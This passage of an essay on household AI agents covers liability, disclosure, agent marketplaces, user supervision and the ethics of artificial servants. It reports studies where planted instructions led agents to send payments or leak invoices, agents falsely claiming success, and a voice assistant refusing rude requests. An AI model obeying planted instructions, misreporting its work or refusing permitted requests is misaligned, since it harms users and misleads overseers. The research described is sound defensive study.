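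A firm can be held liable for what its own chatbot tells customers. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that Moffatt could book immediately and claim the reduction within 90 days. But the airline didn't allow claims after the journey, as another page of its website stated. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. It found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another.

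This small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is sound. If the shop's chatbot tells the daughter's agent that the chair is returnable, the agent should save the answer. By the same logic, she will struggle to disown what her agent tells the shop. She does deserve more sympathy than the airline, because a firm can test and correct its chatbot, while she can't inspect the model she rents.

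| What goes wrong | Who probably bears the loss | What helps the daughter |
|---|---|---|
| The agent buys an unsuitable chair within her limits | She does | A right to return it |
| The shop's chatbot misstates the refund terms | The shop | A saved copy of the answer |
| The agent exceeds her limit, using her login | She does, at least at first | A card with its own limit |
| The agent exceeds a signed limit that the shop could read | The shop or a payment company | The mandate and receipts |
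| An outsider hijacks the agent and spends her money | Unsettled | Bank alerts and a quick report |

Buyers in the European Union can return most online purchases within 14 days, but not train tickets or medicines with a broken seal. American law caps a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use at $50, but a bank may argue that an agent's purchase was authorised because the holder gave the agent authority to use the card.

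She can also try to recover the loss from the agent's supplier, though the supplier's terms may limit what it owes her. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It helps people who are injured by a defective product or whose property is damaged by one, so it could matter if an agent orders the wrong medicine, but it doesn't cover money wasted on a bad purchase.

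### Phoning people who didn't ask for a machine

In May 2018, Google played recordings of Duplex, an experimental system that makes phone calls, booking a haircut and asking a restaurant for a table. Duplex said "um" and "mm-hmm", and the employees apparently took it for a person. After critics called this deceptive, Google promised that Duplex would identify itself.

Duplex could talk naturally because Google had trained it only for a few narrow jobs. Google also built it to hand difficult calls to a human operator. In 2019, a year after a demonstration in which Duplex seemed to need no human help, Google told the New York Times that human operators placed about 25% of the calls and stepped into about 15% of the rest. People were therefore involved in about 36% of calls.

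Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required suppliers of AI systems that talk to people to design them so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A supplier that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. When the agent calls the pharmacy, it should say in its first sentence that it is an AI, because a modern synthetic voice is not obviously artificial.

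The United States has no equally general federal rule. California's 2019 law on bots covers online communication and applies only when someone uses a bot to deceive people in order to sell them something or influence their vote. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI voices count as artificial voices under the 1991 law on telephone calls. Calls to mobile phones that use such voices generally need the recipient's prior consent. An agent therefore runs less legal risk when it calls a pharmacy's landline than when it calls a plumber's mobile.

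None of these rules establishes whether the caller may hear about this patient, which is what the pharmacist most needs to know. Disclosing that the caller is a machine doesn't prove who sent it. Until phone calls have something like a mandate, the father could tell the pharmacy in advance that his daughter may ask about his order. The pharmacist can then send the answer to the number on file, whoever makes the call.

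The larger problem is the number of calls. A phone call used to take as much of the caller's time as of the time of the person who answered, which discouraged unnecessary calls. With an agent, the daughter spends no time on the call. If she has it ask ten plumbers for quotes and each call takes 4 minutes, it uses 40 minutes of their time to save perhaps 30 of hers, and nine of them get no work from it. If 300 patients' agents each phoned a pharmacy twice a day for 2 minutes, its staff would spend 20 hours a day answering them.

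Freedman and colleagues' measure of helpfulness would miss this, because it counts only the costs to the person and the robot. It would also miss the harm to other diners when an agent holds tables at three restaurants until its user makes up her mind, since two of the restaurants may turn guests away.

Suppliers are best placed to prevent this, since they set the defaults for millions of agents. An agent should look for the answer online before it calls, hold only one booking at a time and respect a firm's request for no more automated calls. One answer can also serve many people. In 2018, Google proposed having Duplex ask a shop for its holiday hours once and publish them, so the shop would get fewer calls.

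### When agents bargain with agents

Many firms will respond with agents of their own. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft to study what happens then. Some agents represent customers, and others represent restaurants or building contractors. The customers' agents search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive offers and pay. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

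Each customer wants one to three items, such as a plate of flautas, and one or two extras, such as live music. The customer's gain from a purchase is

U = V × F − P

where P is the price, and F is 1 if the purchase includes everything requested and 0 otherwise. V is the value of a fully satisfactory purchase, set at twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $20 on average, a suitable one at $18 is worth 40 − 18 = $22 to the customer. The same meal without the live music costs her $18 and brings her nothing.

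GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible total when given the three best matches for each request. With an ordinary search, the stronger models still did better than a rule of picking the cheapest business with the right menu.

The agents did worse when given longer lists of results. Lengthening the list from three results to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw.

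The agents also tended to accept the first offer that arrived. Depending on the model and the market, they chose the first of three offers 60 to 100% of the time and the third hardly ever. This does no harm if the offers are equally good, but Bansal and colleagues suspect that the tendency contributes to the losses from longer lists. It would also reward businesses for answering fast instead of charging less. A builder can prevent this by having the surrounding program collect offers for a fixed time and show them to the model together, sorted by price.

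Some businesses in the simulation also cheated by inventing awards, giving false warnings about competitors or planting instructions for the models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics, but GPT-4o and two small open models often sent all their payments to businesses that planted instructions.

A household's obvious worry is that a weaker agent will get worse deals. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each had a $100 budget. Their agents then haggled for a week without consulting them. In the market whose deals the employees actually carried out, the agents agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000, though one man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

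Anthropic secretly ran three other versions of the market. In two of the four, it randomly assigned each employee's agent to run on either Claude Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model. For the same item, a seller got $2.68 more on average with Opus, and a buyer paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so these were differences of 12 to 13%. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

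The employees didn't notice the difference. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus at 4.05 and deals by Haiku at 4.06. Of the 28 who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in three. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference to prices.

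The traders were colleagues selling each other cheap things, and the company that ran the test made both models. A profit-seeking firm with a stronger agent would probably exploit a weak agent more than happened here. But most household purchases have fixed prices. If the daughter spent $2,000 a year on things with negotiable prices, a 12% disadvantage would cost her about $240, as much as a year's subscription to a better agent.

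*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), another simulation of agents haggling over consumer goods, found that buyers' agents with generous budgets tended to accept the first price below the limit instead of bargaining. If she is prepared to pay $60 for the chair but has seen similar ones for $45, she should give the agent a target of $45 and use her card's spending limit to cap the price at $60.

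## What the user has to do

The agent logs in to the father's pharmacy account to order his medicines, and the pharmacy sends a security code to his phone while he is asleep in hospital. The agent can't continue until he wakes and reads out the code, and his daughter won't ask him for it unless she knows the agent is waiting.

Iba called help a two-way street partly because his simulated users did better when they stayed with their helper. Those users only had to ask, pay and wait. A person with a servant agent has more to do, and better agents take over much more of some parts of this work than others.

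| The daughter's part | What a better agent takes over | What it leaves to her |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing what to delegate | Suggests errands it could do | Finding out which ones it does badly, and again after each change of model |
| Explaining the errand | Remembers her preferences and fills in obvious gaps | Facts and wishes that nobody has written down |
| Granting access | Requests the narrowest access that will do | Deciding whether to trust it, and asking her father about his accounts |
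| Answering questions | Asks fewer of them | The hard ones, which depend on her judgement |
| Checking results | Makes fewer mistakes and supplies evidence | Rare mistakes that are difficult to notice |
| Correcting errors | Reverses what software can reverse | Refund disputes, apologies and anything another person has already acted on |

Of the user's tasks, explaining what they want has shrunk the most, because a language model can work from one ordinary sentence. But users now have to grant more access. An agent that orders medicines needs the user's pharmacy login, which nobody would have given to a program that only looked up trains.

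### Delegation as a skill

The best evidence on how well people delegate comes from programming. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions in which some 235,000 people used Claude Code, the company's programming agent. A language model read each session and listed the decisions that mattered. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. The daughter would divide the work similarly if she decided she must arrive before her father and let the agent work out how to search for trains.

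The model also rated how much each user knew about the task. It counted a session as a verified success if there was firm evidence, such as software passing its tests, that the user got what she wanted. Among sessions with the same kind of work and similar value, novices reached verified success in 15%, and users at intermediate level or above in 28 to 33%. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5 to 7% for the others.

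The knowledge that helped was knowledge of the problem. In one of Anthropic's examples, an accountant who has never used a programming language counts as an expert because she can state exactly which rules the accounts must follow and notices when the program gets a case wrong. By the same logic, a daughter who knows her father's medicines should direct an agent better than a software engineer who has never met him. She doesn't need to be an expert, since most of the gain was between novice and intermediate users.

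The study probably overstates how much training would help, though. The model rated users' expertise partly by whether they corrected the agent or it corrected them, so users could look more expert when their sessions went well for other reasons.

### When the user has to act too

In the telephone support tasks of *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the customer has to operate the phone while the agent gives instructions. The agent has 13 tools for the phone company's records, and the simulated customer has 30 tools for actions on the phone, such as reading the status bar or switching off airplane mode. The researchers combined small faults into 2,285 tasks and used 114 of them. At the end of each task, a program checks whether the phone works.

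To measure how hard it is to guide someone, Barres and colleagues also let the agent use all the tools itself. GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 percentage points lower when it had to guide the customer, and o4-mini's was 25 points lower. Agents that had to guide a customer almost never finished repairs that took more than seven actions.

Those models are now old, and LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, a compilation of scores, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3%. Agents can evidently guide a simulated customer through a known procedure. But the score can depend heavily on which model plays the customer, and for some agents, a better simulated customer can raise the score as much as a much better agent model would. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) reports that one agent scored 65.1% when GPT-4.1 played the customer and 92.3% when GPT-5.1 did, while GPT-5.1 as the agent scored about 81% with either.

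People are harder to serve than most simulated customers. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in the 165 shop and airline tasks of the original tau-bench. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Short messages made up 29% of the people's messages, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's when it played the customer. A person might ask for help with a return and give only a first name, leaving the agent to get the other details, while a simulated customer volunteers the full name, e-mail address, order number and date.

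The participants also judged that the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the database check. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the check, which accepts only one final state even when another would satisfy the customer. That must explain some of the disagreement, but Advani found that nearly half of the failures in such conversations ended with a false claim of success, which a customer who sees only the conversation cannot detect. Both explanations are a problem for anyone who wants to judge an agent by asking its users.

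The participants were playing a role and had no money at stake. The daughter has stronger reasons than they did to give the order number and check that the refund arrives.

### How people supervise agents

As programmers gain experience with an agent, they seem to stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share exceeds 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers.

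Anthropic takes the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. The interruptions show that experienced users haven't stopped looking, but they don't show how many mistakes those users miss. People who approve every step also have less reason to interrupt, because they can refuse a bad step before it happens. And the people who reach 750 sessions are those for whom the agent worked well enough that they kept using it.

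People supervise agents less on harder tasks. On the service through which other companies use Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. But Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on the most complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. An agent that asks good questions can therefore reduce how much the user has to watch, though the user still has to know the answers.

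A household should be careful about copying the programmers, because their agents' mistakes are usually easier to undo. If the daughter stops approving each step, she needs limits on what the agent can do while she isn't watching.

### Approval without reading

Asking the user to approve an action protects her only if she reads and understands the request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission requests and that over time they stop paying close attention to them. The 93% doesn't prove inattention, because careful users would also accept nearly every request if nearly all of them were reasonable.

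*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 cases in which agents harmed people's files, and found that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent's actions were approved automatically, which some users allow because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so reading more carefully would have prevented few of these cases.

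In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much users would benefit from better approval requests. In one scenario, the user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is permitted and the file's name looks harmless, so the user can spot the problem only if she knows where the contents came from. Eighty volunteers made 12 decisions each, with 20 volunteers for each request design.

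| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The action, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a sentence stating the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

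Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The sentence about the consequence may have helped too, but the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best design, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. They also found the two fuller designs much more demanding than the short description.

In daily use, people would probably do worse. Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, so the volunteers had good reason to be suspicious. If only 1% of requests were unsafe and a user behaved exactly like the volunteers in the last row, then out of 1,000 requests she would stop about eight of the ten unsafe ones but also refuse about 140 harmless ones. Few people would put up with that for long, and the easiest way to avoid it is to approve more requests, both safe and unsafe.

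Standing rules seem likely to reduce the number of requests. Yan (2026) tested such rules in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people with no software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action. Another relied on an automatic reviewer. The third wrote a rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, that allowed the action, required the agent to ask first or forbade it.

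The people who wrote rules let through 60% of the overreaching actions, about 20 percentage points more than those asked to approve each action and 14.5 points more than the automatic reviewer. They received fewer requests, 10.9 instead of 18, but didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent writing rules. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which only postponed the decision. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through, users had approved 133 themselves.

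The daughter should therefore keep "ask" for the few actions that are serious and hard to undo, and settle the rest in advance. The agent also shouldn't learn too readily from her approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference, so the agent shouldn't stop asking just because she clicked "approve" 20 times when she was tired.

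### Why rare mistakes are harder to catch

People are worse at noticing things they seldom see. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for tools in pictures that imitated baggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Suppose the daughter checks her agent's work with the same success. If the agent gets one errand in ten wrong, it makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 errands, and she misses 16 of them. If a better agent gets one in a hundred wrong, it makes ten mistakes, and she misses three. She is still much better off with the better agent, but she misses about a fifth as many mistakes even though it makes only a tenth as many.

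Her checks also catch fewer mistakes. If each check takes 5 minutes, she catches one mistake per hour of checking with the first agent and one per 12 hours with the second. With the second agent, she gets little practice in recognising mistakes, and those that remain may be more plausible because the agent's own checks have removed the obvious ones.

Checking less is often sensible. Over-reliance means checking less than the error rate warrants, so a user can stop checking refundable train tickets from a very accurate agent without over-relying on it. Suppose one ticket in a hundred is wrong, and a mistake she misses takes an hour more of her time than one she catches. A 5-minute check then saves her less than half a minute on average. With the medicines, a missed mistake takes nine hours more, but the check would still save her only about 4 minutes on average, less than the 5 it takes. She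 should call the pharmacy anyway, because the nine hours don't include the risk to her father's health.

Users go wrong when they carry the habit over from the tickets to the medicines. A supplier could make this less likely by occasionally adding a fake request that users should refuse, as airports add images of weapons to X-ray pictures to keep screeners alert. The supplier would have to tell users about this in advance and make sure nothing happens if they approve a fake request.

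### Skill loss and long-term use

Over the years, a user may lose the skills she needs to check the agent. In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues found signs of this among experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI in late 2021 to help spot growths during bowel examinations. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The patients and the workload may also have changed, so the study can't prove that the AI was responsible. But if a few months of assistance can weaken a skill that doctors use every day, years of it could weaken a household skill.

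Losing some skills is worse than losing others. Forgetting how to compare train fares would do the daughter little harm, but if her father stops keeping track of his medicines, he can't tell when the agent has ordered the wrong ones. In the Vienna project, psychologists raised this concern about older people, arguing that too much assistance removes the learning and practice that daily routines provide. They also worried that virtual conversations might replace visits. The daughter could end up visiting her father less if a servant makes it very easy to call him.

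She can become dependent on the agent even if she loses no skill. After five years, it knows the family's habits, and another supplier's agent would have to learn them from scratch. Her supplier can then raise the price further, or accept more advertising, before she leaves. She can limit this dependence by keeping her standing instructions in her own file and by doing each important errand herself once or twice a year. Her father could fill his own pillbox and have the agent only check it.

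Researchers know much less about living with a servant for years. Payr (2013), in *Virtual Butlers and Real People*, discussed the styles and practices of long-term companion users, but agents that can run whole errands are too new to study this way. Smart speakers are the nearest household equivalent. In 2018, Frank Bentley and colleagues analyzed logs from Google Home speakers in 88 homes, covering 110 days on average. People tried longer commands in some areas but rarely explored new kinds of use. If owners of servant agents behave the same way, many will stick to the first few errands they tried, however capable the agents become.

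### Who gets good service

People who find errands difficult could benefit most from a servant agent, but it may also serve them worst. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared how well an agent served different groups of people in tau-bench's shop tasks. Each participant completed four tasks from a set of 18, and most groups had about 40 people.

The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education and experience with AI. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 people. Differences between young participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria were not statistically significant.

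Age alone wasn't the problem, since among speakers of Standard American English the agent did at least as well with the oldest group as with the youngest. This corrects tau2-bench, where the difficult customer is a 64-year-old retired librarian who gets flustered by technical terms. The agent was GPT-4o, so the gap may be smaller with current models, but a supplier can't assume so without testing. Everyone in the study was proficient in English, so people who speak little English may fare even worse.

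An agent can be a great help to a disabled user or useless, depending on what the user has to do. A blind user may prefer asking an agent for a train to using the railway's website, but she gains little if she then has to approve a long on-screen log. Builders can fix that with spoken summaries. It is harder to help someone with dementia, who may need more service than anyone else but can't reliably explain errands or notice a false report. Someone else has to supervise the agent for him, and that person needs to know what he would want.

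A user's wealth affects how much she can safely delegate, as well as which subscription she chooses. If an agent wrongly spends $300, a wealthy user can wait for the refund, while a poorer one may miss a rent payment. The poorer user should therefore check more and delegate less, so she gets less from the same agent at the same price.

### What employers of human assistants learn

Anyone who hires a human assistant also has to decide what to delegate, explain it, hand over keys and check the work. People learn to do this, and assistants are still worth their pay. Anthropic's data on programming offer some support for this reply to Iba. In sessions that produced code, managers had the highest rate of verified success of the ten largest occupational groups, slightly above software engineers. Their skill in directing people may carry over to agents. But Anthropic also suggests that managers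 may be more likely to confirm that they got what they wanted, which counted as evidence of success.

Users can learn their part, as employers do, and the small gap between intermediates and experts suggests that it needn't take long. However, a human assistant does much of the teaching. She tells a new employer which decisions she needs from him, remembers what went wrong last time and has her own reputation to protect. Her abilities are also fairly predictable, so an employer who has seen her arrange a complicated trip can trust her with a simple one. An agent may arrange the complicated trip well but fail on a website with a moving advertisement, and its strengths can change overnight when the supplier replaces the model.

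Managers are also paid to supervise, while the daughter has to do it in her free time, for errands that may take her only half an hour each. Suppose her agent sends 18 requests a day, as in Yan's experiment, and she spends 33 seconds on each, like the volunteers who read about the combined consequence. She'd spend about 10 minutes a day on approvals, or 60 hours a year.

Suppliers could take on more of the teaching. An agent could start with a few errands it does reliably, show the user what a good request looks like, and tell her after each update which errands to test again. Even then, the agent would still need the security code from her sleeping father. It would have to tell her on Tuesday morning exactly what it needs from him, and she would have to be willing to call the ward.

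## Whether there should be artificial servants at all

A user can give her agent work at three in the morning, contradict herself and switch it off when she is tired of it. Treating a human assistant this way would be cruel, but it is cruel to an agent only if the agent has moral status, meaning that how people treat it matters for the agent's own sake. Few people think today's agents have moral status, but philosophers disagree about whether later ones might, and about what their builders would then owe them.

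### Servants that nobody can wrong

In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that having servants is good as long as nobody is dehumanised, that a robot can be a servant without being a person, and that people rightly own robots. She adds that it would be wrong to let owners think their robots are persons. She counts any digital assistant that talks to people as a robot, and she uses "slaves" to mean owned servants that are not people. In *The Robot Uprising*, an episode of the podcast *Imaginary Worlds*, she says she regrets the title because people took it as permission to treat humanlike beings badly.

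Bryson worries mainly about harm to people. Someone who treats a machine as a friend may give it time that a neighbour needed more, and a firm that treats a machine as responsible can avoid blame. Her example of avoiding blame is an unstaffed railway station where an early Sunday train fails to stop, and nobody is there to apologise or arrange a taxi. Air Canada tried a more extreme version of this when it suggested that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

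Bryson therefore argues that builders have a duty to make robots that their owners owe nothing to. Builders should back up a robot's memory elsewhere and mass-produce its body, so that nobody hesitates to save a person from a fire instead of a robot. They should also design it not to suffer. Bryson thought this would be easy, because a robot finds frustration distressing only if someone programs it to.

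This argument works only if the builder knows what would give a robot moral status and can leave it out. That was reasonable to assume for the hand-written programs of 2010, but today's suppliers train language models on human writing and don't choose most of what the training produces. A backup protects a robot from being lost, but not from suffering while it runs. Training an agent to deny having feelings may reassure its owner, but it doesn't change whether the agent has any.

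### Servants that enjoy the work

In *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007), the philosopher Steve Petersen assumes that a robot could be a full person. He defends designing such robots to want to do work that humans find unpleasant. A robot might enjoy freshly washed clothes as much as humans enjoy a good meal. He compares such a robot to a retriever. People bred retrievers to love fetching, he argues, and throwing a stick for one doesn't wrong it.

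In *Designing People to Serve* (2011), Petersen imagines a machine that makes persons to order. He argues that using it to make a child exactly like one born in the usual way would be no worse than having a child that way. It also seems harmless to add a strong love of mathematics, or of helping others, and he asks why a love of laundry should be different.

One objection is that the laundry robot isn't free, because somebody else chose its desires. Petersen replies that nobody chooses to like food, and that the robot, like a person, could think about its desires and reject them. Another objection is that washing clothes is a poor life compared with making sculptures. But a robot built to sculpt would have been a different robot, so the laundry robot is no worse off for having been made as it is.

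Petersen's conditions are much stricter than his conclusion sounds. Nobody may own such a robot, and it may quit at any time. If people stopped wearing clothes, they would have to give a laundry robot unnecessary laundry to do. A supplier could hardly charge $499 a month for a servant that might leave in the second week, so even if his argument succeeds, it doesn't justify selling artificial persons. He also advises caution, because people who would benefit from robot servants will be tempted to accept bad arguments for them.

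### What is wrong with a willing servant

Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, concedes nearly every point to Petersen. He imagines servants that are about as intelligent as people, enjoy their work, never do anything immoral and could leave at any time. He still thinks that making them would violate their autonomy, because every one of their desires depends on somebody else's. Such a servant wants to vacuum only because a human wants a clean room. Bales compares it to a wife in an example by the philosopher Thomas Hill. She wears what her husband likes and invites the people he likes, but unlike the servant, she has some wishes of her own. Bales argues that such a servant lacks self-respect, and that its makers disrespect it by creating it that way.

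The agent in an assistance game is such a servant, since its only goal is the user's. If an agent built this way had moral status, Bales's objection would apply in full. The objection applies less clearly to Petersen's robot, which likes doing laundry for its own sake. In that case, Bales has to rely on how the robot got its desires and on a theory of autonomy that he admits is controversial.

Bales also denies that an act is wrong only if it leaves somebody worse off. A husband who changes his wife's restaurant order while she is away from the table may do her no harm, but he still wrongs her. A couple who have a child in order to sell it into slavery wrong the child, even if its life is worth living. These examples defeat Petersen's claim that there is no victim if nobody is worse off. But they don't show that a happy servant is a victim, because slavery would frustrate the child's wishes,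 while the servant has no wishes to frustrate. The two philosophers come closest to agreeing about a robot that would be more like a colleague than a servant, because it enjoys helping, has plenty of other interests and can change its mind.

Bartek Chomanski, another philosopher, places the wrong with the builder. In a 2019 paper he accepted that a designed servant might be autonomous, and that making it might do more good than harm. But he argued that someone who fixes another person's aims in advance shows the vice of manipulativeness, being too ready to control other people's lives. Parents shape their children too, so he has to distinguish guidance from excessive control, and it is hard to say where the line falls. In a later paper, *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?*, he argues that the wrong isn't enough to justify making it a crime to build such servants.

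Pruss (2026) objects on Kantian grounds to making artificial persons for any purpose, even to let them live freely, because nobody may impose a purpose on a person's life. This objection seems too strong, since many parents have a child for a reason, such as to give an older sibling company, and don't wrong the child by doing so.

*Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) raises a more practical problem. A person with self-respect will sometimes put its own interests first, so people can't rely on it always to do what they want. The paper's opening example is Klara, the devoted artificial friend in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, who ends up contented in a junkyard. If an agent were a person, the permissions and stop control that protect its user would be a form of captivity, and its builder would have to choose between the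 user's safety and the agent's freedom.

| Argument | What it assumes about moral status | What an unsure builder should do |
|---|---|---|
| Bryson: robots are owned tools | The agent has none, and the builder can make sure of this | Leave out features that might give it moral status, and admit that this is no guarantee |
| Petersen: a happy servant need not be wronged | It is a full person | Not rely on this argument to sell agents that can't quit |
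| Chomanski: making one is manipulative | It is a person, or the builder thinks it may be | Avoid fixing all the aims of anything that might be a person |
| Bales: making one violates its autonomy | It has moral status and a mind about as sophisticated as a human's | Make sure that it lacks moral status, or else that it isn't a mere servant |

Chomanski's argument is strongest when a builder is unsure whether the servant she is making will be a person. If she designs it to want only to serve despite that doubt, she shows a bad attitude even if it turns out not to be a person.

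The number of copies also matters. If a supplier runs a million copies of an agent that it thinks has a 1% chance of having moral status, it takes a 1% risk of wronging a million beings at once, because almost certainly either all the copies have that status or none do. A 1% chance is too small to justify denying people useful help, but large enough to justify easy precautions. In 2025, Anthropic took two such precautions by letting some of its models end persistently abusive conversations and promising to keep the weights of its publicly released models. It keeps the weights partly because people might have obligations to the models. Bryson also wanted robots to be backed up, but so that people would have no obligations to them.

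### The people behind the servant

The people who make an artificial agent work can be wronged, even if the agent can't. In *Figuring Service in Discourses of ICT*, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman compares the software agent to Jeeves, P. G. Wodehouse's perfect valet. She finds a contradiction in wanting such an agent to act independently and still do exactly what its user would have wanted. She also argues that the fantasy lets more people imagine themselves as masters, while hiding the workers on whom the service depends. Her example, taken from the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, is Janet Freed, who transcribed a series of conferences on cybernetics. A man dictates a letter, leaves, and returns to find it on his desk, so it seems to him as if his words had produced it.

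Several assistants of the 2010s relied on human workers. Amy, a scheduling program that wrote polite e-mails, had human trainers who checked its work, and Bloomberg reported in 2016 that some of them spent up to 12 hours a day on it. Facebook's assistant M passed difficult requests to employees. According to a source quoted by Wired when Facebook closed it in 2018, M never handled more than 30% of requests by itself. Duplex also relied on human operators, as 1X's household robot still does for many chores.

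Most of the human labour behind agents based on language models is done before the agent is given an errand. Workers write examples, rate answers and label harmful text, and the resulting model then serves millions of people. Their pay varies widely. Time reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya who labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. In 2025 the Guardian reported starting pay of $16 an hour for contractors who rated answers by Google's models. In October of that year Mercor, which recruits specialists such as doctors and lawyers to train models, said it had 30,000 contractors, who earned $85 an hour on average and $1.5 million a day in total.

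If all of Mercor's spending had gone into one assistant with 1.2 billion users, it would have come to about 46 cents per user per year. Mercor is only one of several such firms, but suppliers could probably pay data workers much better without making an agent noticeably more expensive. Suchman is right that the workers are still there and that users don't see them, but when an agent books a train, a hidden person no longer handles the errand, as one did for M.

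Employing people instead isn't necessarily fairer. The International Labour Organization counted 75.6 million domestic workers in 2021. On average they earned little more than half as much as other employees, and about four in five worked informally. Bryson mentions that Virginia Woolf paid her live-in servants 1% of her own income. Still, a cleaner can tell the daughter that the work takes longer than agreed, whereas someone who labels text in Nairobi can't find out who the daughter is. Suppliers could partly make up for this by publishing what their contractors' workers earn and letting outsiders check the figures.

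Some of the hidden workers are neighbours. If a neighbour makes the father's bed and takes up the rug, the agent may tell the daughter only that the room is ready, so she may never thank the neighbour. A builder can easily prevent this by having the agent's reports name everyone who helped.

### Whether giving orders makes people rude

Some people fear that a man who snaps at his artificial servant all day will start snapping at his nurse too. This worry doesn't depend on the servant's moral status. Kant similarly thought that people owe dogs nothing directly, but that someone who is cruel to animals becomes hard towards people. Petersen replies that people can usually tell who wants what. For example, they don't assume that everybody likes haggis because some people do.

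Experiments so far give him some support. In 2019 Nathan Burton and James Gaskin, of Brigham Young University, found no link between how politely people spoke to digital assistants and how they treated other people. That makes a large effect unlikely, but a study at one point in time can't show how ten years with a servant would affect people.

Children pick up habits from machines. In 2021 Alexis Hiniker and colleagues taught 22 children aged 5 to 10 to say "bungo" to speed up an animated character when it slowed down during a conversation. When a parent deliberately spoke slowly, 68% of the children said "bungo" to the parent, often as a shared joke. Only 18% said it to a researcher they barely knew, so the children also considered whom they were talking to.

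An agent can demand good manners, though people may resent it. Michael Bonfert and colleagues tested this in 2018 with 20 adults and a voice assistant that refused rude requests. The participants said "please" significantly more often, but many said afterwards that a machine had no right to expect politeness. A refusal would be intolerable for a father who needs his medicines. Amazon's optional feature for children, which thanks them for asking nicely, seems a better model.

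What a machine says can also improve how people treat one another. In a 2020 study, Margaret Traeger and colleagues had 51 groups of three play a game with a robot. When the robot admitted mistakes or told personal stories, the players talked to each other more than when it made neutral remarks or stayed silent. The groups met only once, so the effect might wear off in a household that hears the same robot apologise every day.

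### Names, voices and feelings

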